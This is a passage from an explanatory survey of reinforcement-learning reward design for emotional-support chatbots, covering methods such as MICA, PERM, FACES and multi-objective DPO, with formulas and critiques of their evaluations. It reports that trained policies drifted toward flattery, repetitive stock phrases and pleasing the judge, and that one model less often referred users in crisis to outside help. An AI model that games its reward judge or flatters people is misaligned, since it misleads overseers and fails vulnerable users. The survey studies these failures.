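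The reward also depends on which need the reply meets. Reducing the cognitive need from 3 to 1 at the start would have earned only 0.88, because the affective need was larger. Encouraging this seeker to act would have earned a slightly negative reward, because the proactive need was already 0 and another point of progress would have overshot the origin, increasing the distance to 5.10.

Rewarding the distance itself, with higher rewards for shorter distances, would be simpler, but a bad reply to a nearly contented seeker could then score better than an excellent reply to a desperate one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 13.3 on EMPA before training. Rewarding the distance raised its score to 18.2, and rewarding the change in distance raised it to 38.5. Both versions compared each reply's reward with those of all turns in the group.

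### Combining immediate and later effects

A question may do little for the seeker at first and still make the next three replies better. MICA therefore gives each reply a second score, the return, which adds the rewards that follow and discounts them by 5% per turn:

return = r₁ + 0.95 r₂ + 0.95² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reply's own reward and r₂ and r₃ belong to the next two replies. The first reply in the worked example has a return of 0.79. This is slightly more than the total change of 0.76 because the later loss counts for less.

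The two scores need different comparisons. Immediate rewards look much the same early and late in a conversation, so MICA compares them across all turns of the four conversations about a scenario. Returns change systematically with the turn number, partly because an early reply has more of the conversation ahead of it. MICA therefore compares a return only with returns at the same turn in the other conversations, and then gives the two results equal weight:

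advantage = ½ × (return − mean return at this turn) / standard deviation + ½ × (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation

Suppose the returns at turn five are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the reply with a return of 8 scores 1.34 on the first part. If its immediate reward was one standard deviation below the group's mean, it scores −1 on the second part. Its advantage is 0.5 × 1.34 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.17. Training makes this reply slightly more likely even though it briefly set the seeker back.

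This does not fully solve diverging conversations, because MICA still compares returns at turn five from conversations that may have little in common. Rewarding changes in distance removes the direct effect of a bad start, but an irritated seeker may remain harder to help for many turns. The comparison also gets weaker late in long conversations. If only one of the four conversations reaches turn twelve, its return equals the mean, so the first half of the formula contributes nothing.

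### What the denser reward achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained four open models on 727 scenarios, with Qwen3-235B as both seeker and judge. They then tested the models on EMPA's 30 scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles and conversations could last up to 45 turns. EMPA's overall score combines the result of the support with its efficiency and steadiness. A score of 100 is a reference level that the best models can exceed.

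| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 53.5 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| GRPO, one total per conversation | 73.6 | 56.8 | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Immediate reward for each turn | 78.3 | 62.8 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| MICA | 84.2 | 68.4 | 41.5 | 58.2 |

The GRPO version used the same rewards as MICA but added them up, so the comparison isolates the value of keeping them separate. For Qwen3-32B, GRPO scored 4.7 points higher than the untrained model, keeping the rewards separate added another 4.7, and MICA's mixture added a further 5.9. The third row comes from a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, but the change of algorithm explains little of the second gain, because REINFORCE++ scored 74.2 when given one total per conversation.

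Some of MICA's 5.9-point lead may come from comparing replies within the same scenario, since the method in the third row compares them across easy and difficult scenarios. A cleaner test on the two smallest models used each half of MICA's formula alone. The better half scored 38.5 on Qwen3-8B and 54.5 on Qwen2.5-7B, so combining the halves added three to four points.

The mixture also made the results more consistent. Over five trials, Qwen2.5-7B passed an average of 9.0 test scenarios with the equal mixture (standard deviation 0.7) and 8.0 with only immediate rewards (standard deviation 2.6). Conversations grew from about 27 turns to 32 as the weight on returns increased.

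Gains were much smaller outside EMPA. Qwen3-32B rose from 56.5% to 58.2% on EmoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about emotions and how to respond to them, and from 74.0 to 75.7 on EQ-Bench, which uses role-play and analysis tasks. The largest EmoBench gain was four percentage points, for Qwen3-8B. The training therefore seems to have taught something fairly specific to EMPA. The small gains don't prove that MICA failed, since neither test measures how well a model comforts someone over dozens of turns.

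It is unclear whether the policy learned long-term support or the preferences of EMPA's judge, because training and the main test share the same scoring criteria, method of creating characters and rules for updating needs. Using Gemini for the test makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of Qwen3-235B, and training with two other judges changed the final EMPA scores by no more than 2.7 points. But all the judges followed the same criteria, so these checks would not reveal a fault in the criteria.

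MICA's evaluation gives Qwen3-32B a starting score of 68.9, but EMPA's leaderboard lists a model of the same name at 14.8. Neither paper explains the gap, which might come from different prompts or settings. The gap does not affect comparisons between the rows above, but it casts doubt on MICA's claim that the trained model is comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score of 85.1 matches the leaderboard.

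A published example shows how uninformative turn-by-turn scores can be. A seeker celebrates finally learning to parallel park, and the judge gives 11 of the trained policy's 12 replies the same marks, one point on each need. Three replies follow nearly the same pattern, first telling the seeker that he or she did not suddenly become better or stronger and then naming the real reason for the success. EMPA's criteria penalise repeated formulas, but the judge deducts nothing.

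Dense scoring also takes a lot of computation. For the two larger models, the judge took about 50 minutes per training step on eight A100 processors. Outside a simulation, few people in distress would rate every message on three scales. Zhang and colleagues call this reliance on dense feedback MICA's main limitation.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the reply

A reply can also go wrong before the policy writes it, for example because the policy has misread the seeker's mood. In *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes out three steps before replying. It analyses the conversation so far, infers the seeker's emotional state (from a photo of their face as well, if there is one) and chooses a support strategy.

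To provide training data for a reward model that does this, GPT-4o produced reasoning steps and replies for 5,467 conversations. Human annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect and compared GPT-4o's reply with the original. A single reward model judges the steps first and then the reply in light of them. Two separate models could contradict each other, for example if one approved a plan to soothe the seeker and the other approved a reply full of advice.

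| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Three correct reasoning steps, 0.5 each | 1.5 |
| A reply at least as good as the reference | 0.5 |
| A complete output in the required format | 1.0 |

The seeker sees only the reply, but it accounts for just a sixth of the points. An output with three correct steps and a poor reply earns 2.5, while one with a good reply but two faulty steps earns 2.0. PEER also sums the points before passing them to GRPO, so the step scores make the total more informative, but training doesn't reinforce the correct steps separately from the faulty ones.

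The reward model often misses mistakes. On test data it caught 67% of the faulty analyses of the conversation, 30% of the faulty inferences about emotion and 43% of the faulty strategy choices. The untuned model it started from caught between 19% and 23%.

### Discouraging repetition

Wang and colleagues noticed that replies became more repetitive late in training. Their remedy is to divide an output's reward by a penalty that grows with its similarity to the conversation so far and to the other outputs in its group:

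adjusted reward = reward / [(1 + τ × similarity to the conversation) × (1 + τ × similarity to the group)]

The factor τ is close to 0 for very short outputs, so that the policy can still produce greetings, and close to 1 for outputs longer than about 15 words. Suppose τ is 1 and one output has a reward of 2.5, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.6. Its adjusted reward is 2.5 / (1.4 × 1.6) = 1.12. Another output with a reward of 2.0 and similarities of 0.2 and 0.3 has an adjusted reward of 2.0 / (1.2 × 1.3) = 1.28, so it now ranks higher.

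The researchers tested each stage of training on SAGE and on ESC-Eval, where language models rate short conversations with simulated seekers:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | ESC-Eval average | Diversity | Safety | SAGE emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 84.2 | 77.4 | 98.8 | 72.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.0 | 62.6 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 86.6 | 67.9 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
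| Plus repetition penalty | 88.9 | 78.5 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was performance that fine-tuning had taken away. The final model scored 4.7 points higher than the untrained model on ESC-Eval and 12.6 points higher on SAGE, and nearly all of the SAGE gain came from the penalty.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. The penalty raised the diversity rating from 67.9 to 78.5, but a direct measure of shared wording between replies fell only from 0.156 to 0.151. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not reduce diversity compared with the fine-tuned model it started from.

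The penalty coincided with a fall in the safety score from 96.3 to 91.6. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to all similarity. If every reply in a group rightly asks whether the seeker is safe, each loses reward for resembling the others. Restating what the seeker has said also makes a reply more similar to the conversation.

In a separate safety test with 190 high-risk messages, none of the models gave harmful instructions. But when seekers disclosed a crisis, the finished version pointed them to outside help in only 30.8% of its replies, compared with 40.4% for the fine-tuned version and 9.6% for the untrained model.

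### Comparing strategies from the same point

Branching keeps comparisons fair but quickly becomes too expensive. The Affective Flow model, or AFlow, limits the cost by branching over eight support strategies instead of every possible wording, and by exploring the promising branches more often. (RAPO, which uses written feedback, concentrates on pivotal turns instead.) Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, start from 1,500 existing dialogues and build a tree of possible continuations:

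1. From a given point in the conversation, the search picks a strategy, such as asking a question. One language model writes the reply and another answers as the seeker.
2. A third model scores the reply from 0 to 5 for empathy, information, naturalness and strategy. Strategy counts twice as much as each of the others, and the program scales the total to between 0 and 1.
3. The conversation continues for up to three more turns. The average score of those later replies becomes the estimated value of the strategy, or zero if the seeker gives up.
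4. The search updates its estimates for every earlier choice on the path and starts again.

A reply that scores 4 for empathy, 3 for information, 4 for naturalness and 5 for strategy gets (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 2.5 = 0.84. The value of the strategy behind the reply depends on how well the conversation goes afterwards, not on this score.

AFlow trains the policy by treating value as a flow that divides among the branches of the tree. Suppose asking a question leads to two endings worth 0.6 and 0.3, while giving a suggestion leads to one ending worth 0.3. The total flow is 1.2, and 0.9 passes through the question, so the policy should ask a question 75% of the time. A policy trained only to maximise reward might learn to ask one every time.

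For any stretch of a path between points m and n, training minimises

[log F(n) − log F(m) − sum of log π(a | s) along the stretch]²

where F is the flow through a point and π(a | s) is the probability of the strategy chosen at each step. In the example, the flow falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so the probability of the question should be 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. A path with ten steps contains 55 such stretches, and each links earlier choices to later results. They overlap, however, so they do not amount to 55 independent pieces of evidence.

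Under the exact version of this rule, a strategy can become more likely just because the search found more ways to continue from it. For example, two mediocre endings worth 0.4 each receive more flow than one excellent ending worth 0.7. AFlow only approximates the rule, by multiplying the search's average value for each point by a factor that it learns during training.

On dialogues based on ESConv, AFlow scored 63.6 for matching the labelled strategies, with rare and common strategies weighted equally. It scored 55.1 without the flow rule and 53.5 without the tree search, which suggests that both parts matter, but matching labels is a weak measure of support. Comparisons by human experts are more persuasive. The experts preferred AFlow's replies to GPT-4o's in 48.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 16.3%, with the rest tied.

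Training may not fully explain this result. AFlow is also designed to run a smaller search with a simulated seeker before each reply and choose the first strategy on the most promising path, an advantage ordinary chatbots lack. Zou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, more searching makes AFlow less likely to rank two strategies in the wrong order. They acknowledge that the proof applies to the values produced by their simulator and scoring model and does not show that those values reflect what helps real people.

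## Scoring several qualities at once

Because a single score can hide what is wrong with a reply, many researchers score several qualities separately. Most training methods still need a single number for each reply, so researchers must then decide how far a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another.

### Early rewards with several parts

Researchers were adding rewards together before language models could serve as judges. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, trained a model called PARTNER to rewrite peer supporters' posts with more empathy. A reward for empathy alone could have taught it to tell everyone "That must have been really hard for you", so they used four parts:

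reward = 1 × gain in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity

They chose the weights by trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for each part. Fluency has a weight of 10 and empathy a weight of 1, but this does not make fluency ten times as important, because the two are measured on different scales. Empathy runs from 0 to 6, while fluency is the typical probability that a language model assigns to each word. If that probability is 0.05, fluency adds 0.5 to the reward, half as much as a one-point gain in empathy.

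*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot called Supporter, trained on a similar sum of two rewards for eliciting positive emotion and two for coherence. Compared with the strategy-choosing chatbot that came with ESConv, Supporter scored higher on the main emotion reward (0.743 against 0.611) but lower on coherence with the conversation so far (0.681 against 0.710). The researchers accepted the lower coherence as a consequence of steering seekers away from negative topics. Three crowdworkers who chatted with both preferred Supporter overall, by 56.5% to 30.4%, and even found it more coherent. But the emotion reward measures how positive a reply sounds, so it can favour cheerfulness over support. An older chatbot came second on this reward partly by repeating phrases such as "I am glad I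 could help you".

*Muffin* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a fine-tuned LLaMA model to check each reply for empathy, counselling skill and coherence. Instead of summing scores, it labels a reply unhelpful if it fails any one of these checks. Advice given without permission fails the skill check, even if it is kindly worded. By this strict standard, about 30% of the replies from one leading chatbot of the time were unhelpful.

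Muffin has a chatbot write ten replies to each message and labels a reply unhelpful if it has any fault, so a warm tone can't make up for bad advice. It then trains the chatbot to make the helpful replies more likely than the unhelpful ones by a small margin. But a reply with one fault gets the same label as a reply with three, and the chatbot learns nothing from comparing two replies with the same label.

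### PERM: understanding, expression and reception

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) kept graded scores but made it harder for a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. It builds on a theory by Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, the psychologist who developed the questionnaire used to check SAGE. In his empathy cycle, which breaks if any step fails, the supporter understands what the seeker is going through and expresses that understanding, and the seeker then takes it in and feels understood.

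The policy first writes a private analysis of the seeker's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, gives four scores on five-point scales:

| Score | What the judge rates | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The private analysis | Recognising the seeker's feelings, their cause and the need behind them |
| Expression | The reply | Warm, natural wording that fits the seeker's mood, without stock phrases |
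| Reception | The reply | Leaving the seeker feeling understood and supported |
| Bystander | The reply | Clarity, accuracy and brevity, without repetition or flattery |

After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, PERM combines the first three with a harmonic mean and uses the bystander's score as a penalty:

empathy = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

reward = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − bystander)

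Suppose a reply scores 0.75 for understanding, 0.75 for expression and 0.25 for reception.

1. The empathy score is 3 / (1.33 + 1.33 + 4) = 0.45. An ordinary mean would have been 0.58.
2. If the bystander's score is 0.75, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
3. The reward is 0.45 − 0.125 = 0.325.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 opening messages, at a cost of less than $30 for the judge. They then tested it on EQ-Bench3, where an LLM judge rates how well a model handles difficult social situations:

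| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | EQ-Bench3 score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuned on human replies | 38.2 |
| Trained with PARTNER's type of reward | 59.7 |
| RLVER's released model | 61.8 |
| Trained with a general-purpose reward model | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |

RLVER's model had different training data, so its row is only a rough comparison. The general-purpose reward model is a fairer comparison, and PERM beat it by 4.3 points.

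Most of this lead seems to come from scoring the analysis. Without the understanding score, PERM also fell to 62.3. It fell by 1.7 points without the bystander, 1.0 without reception, and only 0.4 without expression, a drop that could be noise. All these tests combined the remaining scores with a harmonic mean, so they do not show whether it works better than an ordinary mean.

The bystander did affect the style of the replies. Without it, the policy's warmth rating rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its rating for balancing understanding with practical help fell from 13.4 to 12.5. The researchers also saw more fawning replies when the bystander's weight was low. When the weight was too high, the policy became cautious and learned empathy more slowly.

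In one study, 68 people compared PERM's replies with those of the model trained on the general-purpose reward. For the EQ-Bench3 situations, they preferred PERM's empathy 66.7% of the time and its overall handling 72.2% of the time. For more everyday messages, the figures were 50.0% and 61.1%. The margins of error are about ten percentage points, so PERM had no detectable advantage in empathy on everyday messages, even though these came from the same source as its training data.

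One of the paper's examples suggests a possible reason. Emily, a mother, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model replies that this is wonderful. The PERM version calls the moment "a little bittersweet", tells her she deserves the peace, suggests a candle or a book and asks two questions. The researchers prefer this reply because it recognises that Emily must be tired. But Emily never said she was tired, and some parents would rather enjoy the quiet. Because PERM's criteria reward finding hidden feelings, the policy may learn to find them where there are none. It trained only on single replies, so no seeker could correct it.

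### How the combining rule changes the winner

The choice of rule matters most when one reply is uneven and another is merely decent. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for understanding, 0.9 for expression and 0.1 for reception, while reply B scores 0.6 on all three:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
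| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.60 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.22 | B |
| Veto on any score below 0.5 | Fails | Passes | B |

Giving reception more weight in the ordinary mean would also put B ahead, but changing the weights does not always work. If three replies score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two qualities, any weighted average gives at least one of the uneven replies 0.5 or more. The balanced reply always averages 0.45, so it can't rank first. The harmonic mean does rank it first, with 0.45 against 0.18 for each uneven reply.

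The harmonic mean also rewards the policy most for improving a reply's worst quality. If reply A's reception rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the harmonic mean rises from 0.25 to 0.42. If its understanding rises from 0.9 to 1.0 instead, the harmonic mean rises by only 0.002. The ordinary mean would rise by 0.03 in both cases.

However, this gives errors in the lowest score a larger effect on the combined score. In the worked example for PERM, if the judge gave reception 0.5 instead of 0.25, the empathy score would rise from 0.45 to 0.64, more than twice the change in the ordinary mean. With a noisy judge, training may fit the policy to these errors.

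*ESCRAG-R1* avoids weights by using only clear-cut comparisons. GPT-5 rates two replies on seven measures from the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge. The researchers keep the pair only if one reply is at least as good on every measure and better on three or more. They would discard replies A and B because each is better at something. The 3,667 remaining pairs should have fairly reliable labels, but none involves a trade-off. The reward model is therefore trained without pairs like A and B, though it still has to rank such replies when the policy produces them.

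### Equal weights can be far from equal

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, chose the simplest weights. Their policy writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, an emotion label and a reply, and the reward has three equal parts:

reward = ⅓ × correct format + ⅓ × correct emotion label + ⅓ × rubric score

An LLM judge scores the reply on relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the chatbot's persona, and safety, and the program combines these into the rubric score. If all five count equally, safety makes up only a fifteenth of the reward. The worst possible safety score then lowers the reward by at most 0.07, whereas a wrong emotion label lowers it by 0.33, even though the seeker never sees the label.

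GRPO distorts the balance further because it compares replies within a group, so a part's influence on training depends on how much its scores vary within the group as well as on its weight. Once every reply has the correct format, the format score is the same for all of them and has no effect on their advantages. The emotion label is either right or wrong, so it can create a large gap between two replies, while rubric scores usually differ by less. A reply with a rubric score of 0.6 and the right label gets a total of 0.87, while one with a perfect rubric score but the wrong label gets 0.67.

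The results show how little this reward added to supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Version | Correct emotion labels | Empathy (1–5) | Persona consistency (1–5) | Safety (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.5% | 2.59 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 66.4% | 3.74 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Kardia-R1 | 66.5% | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.66 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for almost all of the gain in emotion labelling and empathy. Reinforcement learning improved persona consistency more noticeably and safety a little, but on Gemma-2B, the smallest model tested, safety fell from 4.58 to 4.53. Three psychology experts compared replies in 160 cases and tended to prefer Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a specialised counselling model. They did not compare it with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, so their preference is weak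 evidence of the reward's effect.

### FACES: no credit for understanding without support

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, designed their reward for a specific failure, in which a model correctly works out what is wrong and then gives a poor reply. Their policy sees the conversation along with images of the seeker. It describes what it sees, infers the emotion and the situation, picks a support strategy and writes a reply. Image-matching and text-matching programs score the first two steps, and an LLM judge scores the rest. The judge uses three differently worded prompts, and FACES averages the results to reduce noise. The reward is

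reward = mean(visual, emotion, situation) × strategy × reply

Output in the wrong format gets zero. Otherwise, FACES multiplies a combined understanding score by the strategy and reply scores. Suppose one response scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three kinds of understanding but only 0.25 for both strategy and reply, while another scores 0.6 on everything. The first has the higher ordinary mean, 0.64 against 0.6, but FACES gives it 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22. A high score for one kind of understanding can still make up for a low score for another, so an ambiguous photo does not ruin a good response's score, but good understanding cannot make up for a bad strategy or reply.

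Ren and colleagues compared this rule with three others by applying all four to the same 1,829 responses. They counted a response as a critical failure if its strategy or reply score was in the bottom quarter. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter when responses were ranked by the ordinary mean, and none of it when they were ranked by the geometric mean, the lowest score or the FACES rule.

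The difference was smaller within groups of responses to the same prompt, which is where GRPO compares them. A critical failure ranked first in 14.9% of groups under the ordinary mean and in 11.1% under the FACES rule. A combining rule can only reorder the responses in a group, so if all of them are bad, a bad one will rank first. The test is also partly circular, because it defines failure by the same two scores that the FACES rule multiplies. The failures that the ordinary mean ranked highly did look worse on average by three independent measures, but there were only 11 such failures.

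Unlike PEER, FACES also uses the separate scores to assign credit within the output. The score for reading the seeker's emotion affects only the passage about emotion, the strategy score affects only the passage about strategy, and so on. FACES ranks the responses in a group on each quality and turns the ranks into advantages. With four responses, the best gets 1.5, the next 0.5, and the others −0.5 and −1.5.

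FACES then reduces positive advantages in responses that are poor overall, so good understanding earns less credit when it does not lead to a good reply. If the response with the best emotion passage has a fifth of the highest total reward in its group, FACES multiplies that passage's advantage by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which leaves 0.42. Negative advantages keep their full size.

This routing seems to matter more than the combining rule. One automatic measure, the gap in empathy between the policy's replies and reference replies, was 0.36 for the full system, 0.41 without the multiplication and 0.49 without the routing.

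Three human annotators preferred FACES to FIRES, the best earlier system, in 75.3% of 450 cases and preferred FIRES in 14.0%. They preferred FACES to GPT-4o in 76.0% of cases. However, Ren and colleagues showed them only the first 15 words of each reply, to rule out a preference for longer replies. This probably disadvantages chatbots that take longer to reach their point, so the comparison with GPT-4o deserves little weight.

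### Empathy against safety

The conflict between what people like and what is good for them also arises between separately scored qualities. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, asked 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder within the past two years what they valued in therapy. Of these, 124 were university students and 211 came from an online research platform. They rated five criteria:

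- empathy
- active listening
- support for self-motivated change
- trust and rapport
- respect for the patient's autonomy

Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of the patients, but all five criteria received average importance ratings between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion because they considered it non-negotiable, whether or not patients asked for it.

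The survey participants did not judge any replies for the training data. The researchers turned 150 of their questionnaires into personas, each with the person's background, diagnoses and preferences, and GPT-5 played the personas. The procedure was as follows:

1. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit.
2. For each post, 50 personas ranked the five replies on each criterion. A first place earned 10 points and a last place −10, with 5, 0 and −5 in between.
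3. The replies with the most and fewest points on a criterion became a preference pair for that criterion.
4. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each criterion's pairs.

They then combined the criteria with multi-objective DPO. Ordinary DPO on the empathy pairs would simply raise the more empathetic reply, y⁺, relative to the less empathetic one, y⁻. The multi-objective version also takes account of which reply is safer:

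loss = −log σ( [β × D − w₂ × M] / w₁ )

D measures how much the policy has raised the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with the starting model. M is the safety score of y⁺ minus that of y⁻. The weights for empathy (w₁) and safety (w₂) are both 0.5 in the first experiment.

At the start of training, D is 0. If the more empathetic reply is also two points safer, M is 2 and the expression inside σ is −2. The update's strength is proportional to 1 − σ(−2), or 0.88. If the more empathetic reply is two points less safe, that factor is 0.12. The update is therefore about seven times as strong when the more empathetic reply is also the safer one.

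For any single pair, however, the update always favours the more empathetic reply, and a poor safety score only weakens the update. Beikzadeh and colleagues write that safety should be a hard constraint and that including it in the objective prevents models from sacrificing safety. The formula does not guarantee this, because it treats safety as a weighted preference like the others.

The first experiment compared seven models on 600 new posts. For each post and each pair of models, GPT-5 played 50 personas that had no part in the training, and the majority vote decided which reply won. The table shows the average share of comparisons that five of the models won:

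| Training | Wins on empathy | Wins on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Multi-objective DPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| One loss that treats both as main goals | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety lowered the model's win rate on empathy by 16 points and raised its win rate on safety by 15. A safety win rate of 47.8% means that simulated patients judged the model's replies safer than those of the other six models slightly less than half the time. It does not mean that fewer than half the replies were safe. The percentages would change if the researchers added or removed a competitor, even if every reply stayed the same.

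The safety gain shrank as the number of criteria grew. When trained on only empathy and safety, the model beat the untrained one on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. A second experiment tested three models trained on four or five criteria plus safety. The untrained model won 46.8% of its safety comparisons against them, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to training being spread across more goals. If all six criteria had equal weight, for example, safety's share would fall from a half to a sixth.

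The choice of criteria also mattered. A model trained on the five survey criteria and safety won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference. A model trained on safety and four general rules of good conversation (say enough, be truthful, be relevant and be clear) won 56.9%. The untrained model won 1.1%.

The simulated patients preferred the survey-based model to the untrained one in virtually every case, but clinicians saw a much smaller difference. Six licensed professionals compared the two models on 100 posts without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the survey-based model overall for 64 posts and the untrained one for about 27, and the rest were tied.

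The clinicians also agreed little with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Kappa can be low when most votes go the same way, because raters would then often agree by chance, but these values are still little reason to trust any one clinician's verdict.

GPT-5 chose the trained model for every post on which the clinicians were not tied. It matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of those posts, as would any program that always chose the trained model. Beikzadeh and colleagues point out that individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues on only 65.5%. On safety, where GPT-5's answers varied, it matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for individual clinicians. The study supports the claim that clinicians tend to prefer the trained model, but not that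 simulated patients can replace clinicians as judges.

### What separate scores still allow

All these methods end with one number, so the feedback the policy receives is still largely scalar. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for understanding and 0.3 for reception gets the same combined score as one that scores 0.3 and 0.9, whether the method uses the arithmetic or the harmonic mean. FACES is a partial exception because it sends each score to its own part of the output, but the reply as a whole still gets only one score.

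Separate scores let a developer spot problems that a rising overall rating would hide. In PERM, for example, the bystander's score fell while the empathy score rose, which showed that the policy was learning to flatter.

Separate scores also let a developer change priorities without collecting new judgements. Beikzadeh and colleagues could give safety more weight by retraining the policy with the same reward models. PsyCoPref averaged the scores for its seven principles before labelling the preferred reply, so the same change would require relabelling the pairs and training a new reward model.

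A third use is to set a floor. A rule could reject any reply whose safety score is below 0.8, however empathetic, which no choice of weights in an ordinary sum can guarantee. But the floor depends on the judge's accuracy, and a strict floor with a noisy judge will reject good replies. If every reply in a group falls below the floor and gets zero, the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

Separate scores still miss any quality that nobody thought to include, and they may not measure different things. Beikzadeh and colleagues found that active listening overlapped so much with their other criteria that they also trained a version without it. When one LLM judge gives all the scores, its general assessment of a reply may influence each of them, so a reward with five parts may contain little more information than one overall rating.

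The weights also remain a value judgement. The people surveyed put empathy first, the researchers insisted on safety, and no experiment can settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Supporter changes its emotional goals as the conversation progresses, but the other methods apply the same rule throughout, even though someone who has just started to explain a problem needs a different kind of reply from someone in danger.

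## Adapting the reward to the person and the moment

A fixed rubric scores every reply by the same criteria, whoever the seeker is and however far the conversation has gone. Suppose someone writes that they have just lost their job. A reply listing the steps for claiming benefits may feel cold that day but could be what they need two days later, when they ask how to pay the rent. A rubric that always gives practical help a fifth of the marks probably gives it too much weight at first and too little two days later. Another seeker might have wanted the list straight away.

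Scores from a fixed rubric can still reflect the conversation, because the judge reads it before scoring the reply. PERM's judge considers whether the wording fits the seeker's mood, and MICA's reward depends on which needs are still unmet. But the criteria themselves stay the same. Two methods from 2026 rewrite the criteria, CARE for each turn and PereGRM for each user.

### Matching support to need

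The idea that support should fit the need comes from psychology, where optimal matching theory holds that people benefit from support to the extent that they receive the kind they need. *When support is needed*, a study of an online forum for people with alcohol use disorder, explains that some people make the need fairly clear by asking a question. In other cases, the supporter has to infer it from what the person discloses.

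Feeney and Collins (2015), in *A New Look at Social Support*, call support responsive when its type and amount fit the situation and the person's needs. In their account, someone in trouble needs a safe haven, meaning comfort, acceptance and some relief from the burden. Once they have that, a supporter can also help them build strengths, act and see the setback differently. Someone who spends all day in bed after losing a job may eventually benefit from encouragement to retrain, but they need comfort first. People who dislike showing vulnerability may find it hard to seek comfort, while those who fear losing others may find it hard to seek support for becoming more independent.

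Culture may matter too. *Social Support in Two Cultures* predicted that European Americans would find support more effective when they had asked for it, and that people in Japan would find requested support less effective.

*One-size-fits-all or friend-specific*, a study of friendships, reports that people partly tailored their support to the particular friend but also tended to give certain kinds of support to all their friends.

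This work gives developers a good reason to adapt the reward, but no formula. Nobody has established how much more weight the reward should give to comfort than to advice in the third turn of a conversation, so CARE has to learn this from data.

### How CARE scores a reply

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) built CARE around the cognitive, affective and proactive needs from EMPA. They also cite Zaki's *Integrating Empathy and Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (2020), which distinguishes working out what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and wanting to improve the person's wellbeing. These categories match CARE's only loosely, because CARE's affective empathy means recognising and validating a feeling, which a chatbot can do without sharing it.

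Before the policy replies, a separate model called the generator reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric. It gives each kind of empathy a weight, with the three weights adding up to 1, and writes a few criteria for each. Huang and colleagues give three examples of the weights:

| Seeker's situation | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complicated conflict over a possible break-up | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
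| A parent who sees a son's withdrawal as their own failure | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A leaking pipe and a brother who doesn't respond | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The criteria are much more specific than PERM's. One rubric used to train the generator is for a seeker who wants to know what an old friend is really thinking but feels it would be strange to ask directly. It rewards a reply for validating the awkwardness, suggesting a low-pressure way to get in touch, and leaving the choice to the seeker. The rubric describes what earns each score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.

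An LLM judge then scores the reply on every criterion, and the program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

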